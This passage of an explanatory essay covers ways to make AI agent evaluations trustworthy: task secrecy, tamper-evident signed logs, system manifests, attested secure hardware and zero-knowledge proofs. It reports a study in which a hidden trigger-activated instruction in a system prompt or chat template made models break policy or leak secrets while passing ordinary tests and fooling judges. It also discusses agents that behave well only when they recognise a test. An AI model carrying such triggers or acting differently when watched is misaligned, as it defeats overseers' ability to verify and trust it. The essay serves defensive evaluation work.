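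A score from one task is very noisy, so the evaluator will want to draw more. Drawing 16 tasks cuts the standard error, the usual measure of that noise, to about a quarter. But if the evaluator reveals each task after using it, the developer also learns about the pool 16 times as fast. Suppose there are N possible tasks and the evaluator reveals k of them in each of t rounds. In the case that Truong and colleagues analyse, the upper limit on the loss from narrow training is proportional to:

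kt / (kt + N)

With 400 possible tasks and 16 revealed each month, this fraction reaches about 32% after a year. With one task a month, it reaches about 3%. These figures are upper limits on how bad the problem can become, not predictions.

The evaluator can recover much of the benefit by adding tasks where its pool has gaps, for example after users report failures that the test didn't predict. Truong and colleagues simulated this with questions from an existing benchmark. The loss kept growing with a fixed pool, but rose and then fell with regular updates. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the pool slowly, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default. Their simulated developer is much simpler than a real company, but the advice seems sound. It may be hard to put into practice, since HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added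 only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Keeping the tasks secret also prevents readers from judging them. Cedar could publish a hash of its tasks before the test and release the tasks once it stops using them. Readers could then check that Cedar hadn't swapped any tasks, and judge their quality. Until then, Alder remains a likely source of leaks. If the agent runs on Alder's servers, the tasks have to pass through them, and Alder could keep a copy.

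### Making the records hard to change

Cedar's sampling and rescoring both depend on files from Brook's computers. If someone deleted the log entry showing that the agent had opened the forgotten folder, Cedar could not detect the deletion unless the log were tamper-evident.

The harness signs each log entry with a secret key as it writes it. A program then hashes the entries, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, represents the whole log. Brook regularly sends the latest root to an outside organisation, which acts as a witness. Later, Cedar recalculates the root from the entries and compares it with the witness's copy. If anyone has changed or removed an entry since Brook sent that copy, the roots won't match.

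This takes very little computing. Cedar needs only about 20 hashes to check that one entry belongs to a log of a million. Organising it beforehand is harder, because Brook has to find a witness and keep the signing key away from the agent.

Simpler checks, such as comparing file sizes, can miss almost every change. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that found 298 of its public web pages had changed between two readings, though 294 of them were still exactly the same size.

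Ghanem and Al-Bander sort evidence into four grades by who could have falsified it without being detected. They use the grade as one part of an audit's independence score.

| Grade | Type of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, or anyone who controls its records |
| 1 | An ordinary log | The organisation that runs the system or stores the log |
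| 2 | A signed log with an outside witness | An organisation that invents entries before they enter the log |
| 3 | A record from attested secure hardware | Somebody who has broken the hardware's security |

The agent's claim that it traced a fault by reading the code has grade 0. Brook's harness log has grade 1, because Brook can change it but the agent can't. An outside witness would raise the log to grade 2. Brook could then no longer delete an entry unnoticed, but Brook could still make up a whole run and log it. The evidence for a conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record that the conclusion depends on. If Brook relies on the agent's explanation of why it opened a customer file, a perfect log of everything else doesn't raise the grade.

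These grades measure whether somebody could have changed a record, not whether the record is complete. The company with the changed web pages also found 82 addresses where its software might have saved only part of the page. For 74 of them, the saved copy was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most the software would read. A hash of such a copy is correct, and a witness can confirm it, but it covers only the part that was saved.

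Brook's harness could have a similar limit. If it saved only the first eight megabytes of each transcript and the agent opened the forgotten folder near the end of a long run, the log would be genuine but would lack the crucial step. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want evaluators to state in each important record whether the recording finished, what the record was drawn from, and what they left out and why. Brook should also log each run before starting it, so that runs it later abandons are still on record.

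### Matching the tested system to the deployed one

Even a complete record of Brook's test describes only the system Brook tested. The system the bank will use includes the model, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), its tools, the documents it can search and the surrounding software. Alder could change any of these after the test.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested whether an evaluator would notice a hidden instruction in a model's system prompt. The instruction took effect only when a user's message contained a particular trigger. On the ordinary test suite, which never used the trigger, a model with 7 billion parameters made the same decisions with the instruction as without it on every task. On 58 further prompts that contained the trigger, the modified model broke a policy or revealed a secret in 81.0% of cases. With two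 other models, the rates were 48% and 100%.

Repeating the ordinary suite would not have helped, because the two systems behaved identically on it. If one in 10,000 random prompts contained the trigger, an evaluator would need to try about 10,000 on average to find it.

Better judges didn't solve the problem either. Su and colleagues also made six simpler changes, such as replacing the model or altering its tools. Fixed scoring rules accepted 88.6% of the modified systems' outputs on average, and a judge based on GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%. Most of these answers were still correct, so a good judge would accept them. When the researchers asked the same judge to look for signs of tampering, it flagged 54.0% of the clean system's outputs and 52.6% of those from a system with a changed prompt.

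Su and colleagues detected the hidden instruction without any test prompts by comparing hashes. They compared the expected system's manifest, a list with a hash for each part of the system, with the running system's manifest. Only the system prompt's hash differed, so the comparison also showed which part to inspect.

A manifest can reveal changes only to the parts it covers. Su and colleagues put the same instruction in the chat template, which arranges messages before they reach the model. The manifest left out the template, so every hash matched, but the system caused harm in 86.2% of the triggered cases. A harmless rewording of the system prompt changed the prompt's hash without changing any decisions, so somebody has to investigate each mismatch.

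The experiment shows that a good result on a test suite can't establish which system produced it. An honest update could make the product differ from the tested system just as easily as a malicious one. The experiment used made-up tasks and fairly small models, and the researchers planted the harmful instruction themselves, so it doesn't show that any developer has done this.

Brook could print the manifest in its report with almost no extra work. The bank's contract could then require Alder to provide a new manifest whenever it changed the system. But if the agent runs on Alder's servers, the bank depends on Alder to calculate the hashes honestly, and a company that wanted to hide a change could send the old ones. Outsiders can instead try to identify a model from its answers. Su and colleagues chose correctly among three possibilities 76.7% of the time, but their method can't reveal a new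 system prompt or tool. They also cite Cai and colleagues, who found that such tests need many queries and miss subtle substitutions.

A matching manifest wouldn't address the concern about evaluation awareness, because an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test has the same hashes in Brook's sandbox and in the bank.

### Running the test in secure hardware

Secure hardware can prove which software ran without relying on Alder's word. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory, which even the computer's owner can't read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to run evaluations in which the developer never reveals its model and the evaluator never reveals its tests:

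1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
2. The secure environment starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that identifies both the software and the key.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the statement. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the tests.
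4. The environment runs the tests on the model in a sandbox and produces an overall score.
5. The hardware signs a second statement, which links the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the data. The environment publishes this in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model in another secure environment, that environment checks the model's hash against the log and signs each answer.

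This rules out an invented score, a switched model, an altered test and an accidental mix-up of results. The last step also links the tested model to the deployed one, which a developer's own manifest can't do reliably. Alder also wouldn't see Cedar's secret tasks. But the hardware would still have signed Brook's 64%, which included the 16 copied repairs, because the program did produce that score.

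Readers also have to trust the company that makes the hardware, which in this prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack such environments. An evaluator could repeat the test on several makers' hardware so readers could choose which maker to trust, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the tests.

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called this the most promising way to keep both sides' material private, but did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters (*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*). Schnabl and colleagues soon ran a model with 8 billion parameters this way, but they had to compress it to fit into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model on an ordinary graphics processor. If Alder sells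 the full model, an attested score for a compressed version only approximates the full model's score.

The prototype was also slow and expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the same work on the graphics processor, and produced fewer than two tokens a second instead of 202. At those prices, the 50 billion tokens in Brook's evaluation would cost $2.9 million instead of $60,000, even if Alder's agent were that small.

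Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors instead of graphics processors, since the price was still $2.61 on the same type of processor without the secure environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on secure graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use, which would cut Brook's bill to about $300,000. They hadn't built that version, and the secure graphics processors they considered couldn't yet be combined to run one large model.

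Brook's agent also runs commands and edits files, so the hardware would have to attest those actions too. In the procedure Ghanem and Al-Bander describe for checking them, an auditor compares the hardware's statement with the published software, confirms that the signing key belongs to it, and checks each important entry's signature and its place in the witnessed log. She then repeats the important checks using a different model. This could establish that the agent opened the forgotten folder, but the auditor would still have to recognise that it shouldn't have.

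### Proving the result mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Alder could use one to prove that a model with a certain hash gave a certain answer, without revealing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Readers would need to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not Alder, Brook or a hardware maker.

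*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check a model's test results without rerunning the model. The developer first translates the model into a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and creates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The developer then runs the model on the test questions as usual and, for each answer, makes a proof that those operations and the model's secret weights produced it. Finally, the developer publishes the proofs with the score, and anyone can check them quickly.

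The developer can publish every answer with its proof, so readers can rescore the test and look for other problems, such as a face-recognition system that works less well for some groups. Or it can keep the answers private and add a proof that the score is correct. This protects the developer's material but takes more computing and gives readers less to examine.

The proofs rule out invented answers and a change of model partway through the test. They don't show that the questions were good, that the model had never seen them, or that it performed as well as it could. For an agent, they would cover the text the model wrote but not what happened when the harness ran the model's commands.

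Making the proofs takes a very large amount of computation for language models because each token needs its own proof. A 1,000-token answer needs 1,000 proofs, although many computers can work on them at once. South and colleagues demonstrated their method on image classifiers and small language models, and Schnabl and colleagues describe this type of proof as orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware. Brook couldn't realistically prove its whole evaluation this way.

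Checking a few answers afterwards is more practical. South and colleagues suggest that a provider answer customers immediately and produce a proof only on request. If Alder secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of the bank's requests, the bank would have a 95% chance of catching it by challenging 59 random answers, the same number as for the transcripts. Here the bank doesn't need to recognise anything suspicious, because Alder can't produce a valid proof for an answer that the tested model would not have given. But the bank has to wait until it has received the answers before choosing which ones to challenge. Otherwise, Alder could use the tested model for those and the cheaper one for the rest.
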